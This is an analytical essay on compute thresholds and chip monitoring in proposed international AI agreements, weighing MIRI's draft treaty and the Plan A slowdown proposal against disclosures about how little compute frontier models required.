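Anyone with satellite images and building permits can spot a site big enough for the largest training runs, as Epoch AI's data on xAI's Memphis clusters illustrate. The chips for a much smaller run would fit in an ordinary data centre. An agreement that covers only the largest runs could therefore rely partly on watching buildings from outside, but one with a lower compute threshold would require knowing where the chips are.

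Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, set a low limit on training compute in their draft treaty of November 2025. The parties, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and monitor those above 1e22. They would register clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep them in facilities open to inspection. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need five years to perform 1e24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so registration would make it harder to carry out a banned run in secret. The draft also restricts research that could make the limits ineffective, including work on more efficient training.

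Inspectors would need very accurate records of the world's chips. If they could account for 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 would still be missing. In 90 days those chips could complete six runs of 1e26 FLOP, 60 of 1e25 or 600 of 1e24. Each tenfold reduction in the compute needed for a dangerous model would therefore let the same missing chips train ten times as many. Public data are far less complete, with Epoch AI's survey of data centres covering about 26% of the world's AI computing power. Governments could do much better by requiring chip makers and owners to report sales and transfers, but they would first have to account for the chips that companies have already sold.

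### The debate after Anthropic's disclosure

Within a day of the disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, backslashN argued on LessWrong that it was really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The example was Plan A, a proposal for a lasting slowdown in AI development in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing would be safe as long as governments monitored every cluster large enough to exploit the advances, and AI development would have to move fast enough to stay ahead of the smaller, unmonitored clusters. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, and backslashN wondered whether they already were.

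A commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects would be easier than Plan A had modelled, so a pause could not last as long. The disclosure suggested that training a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders had thought and that algorithmic advances are easier to find. The second point matters more under a plan that makes all such advances public.

Nesov replied that everything depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3e26 FLOP. If he is right, and methods that have become available since its training make each operation three times as effective, a developer would still need 1e26 FLOP to match it today, and more to match Fable 5.2.

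On Nesov's figures, a secret copy of Fable 5.0 would need about 32,500 H100s for three months, drawing 55 megawatts. That would be conspicuous for anyone but a government or a very large company, so the disclosure alone doesn't make monitoring hopeless. But both of his inputs are guesses, and he had just cut his estimate for another Claude model by a factor of nearly four. Algorithmic progress would also reduce the hardware needed. After two more years of progress at 3x a year, the same capability would take about 1.1e25 FLOP, or 3,600 H100s for three months. At 6x a year, it would take 2.8e24 FLOP, or 900 H100s.

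Those rates come from an industry whose research compute has been growing severalfold a year. An agreement that capped compute and restricted research would probably slow them down, so Scher and colleagues' draft is less exposed to this problem than Plan A, which would keep algorithms improving and publish the results. The draft's ban also starts at 1e24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit Anthropic disclosed. Someone would have to train a dangerous model with less than 1e24 FLOP to undermine the ban. Anthropic's statement that many of its models took "considerably less" than 1e26 doesn't show how close anyone has come.

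Magic's unusually efficient model is a more worrying case for the draft, because its training run used 1.6e23 FLOP, an amount the parties would monitor but allow. If Magic's methods work as well for the abilities that concern governments as they reportedly do for predicting text, even a limit of 1e24 FLOP would be too high, and the parties would have to inspect how developers use much smaller clusters.
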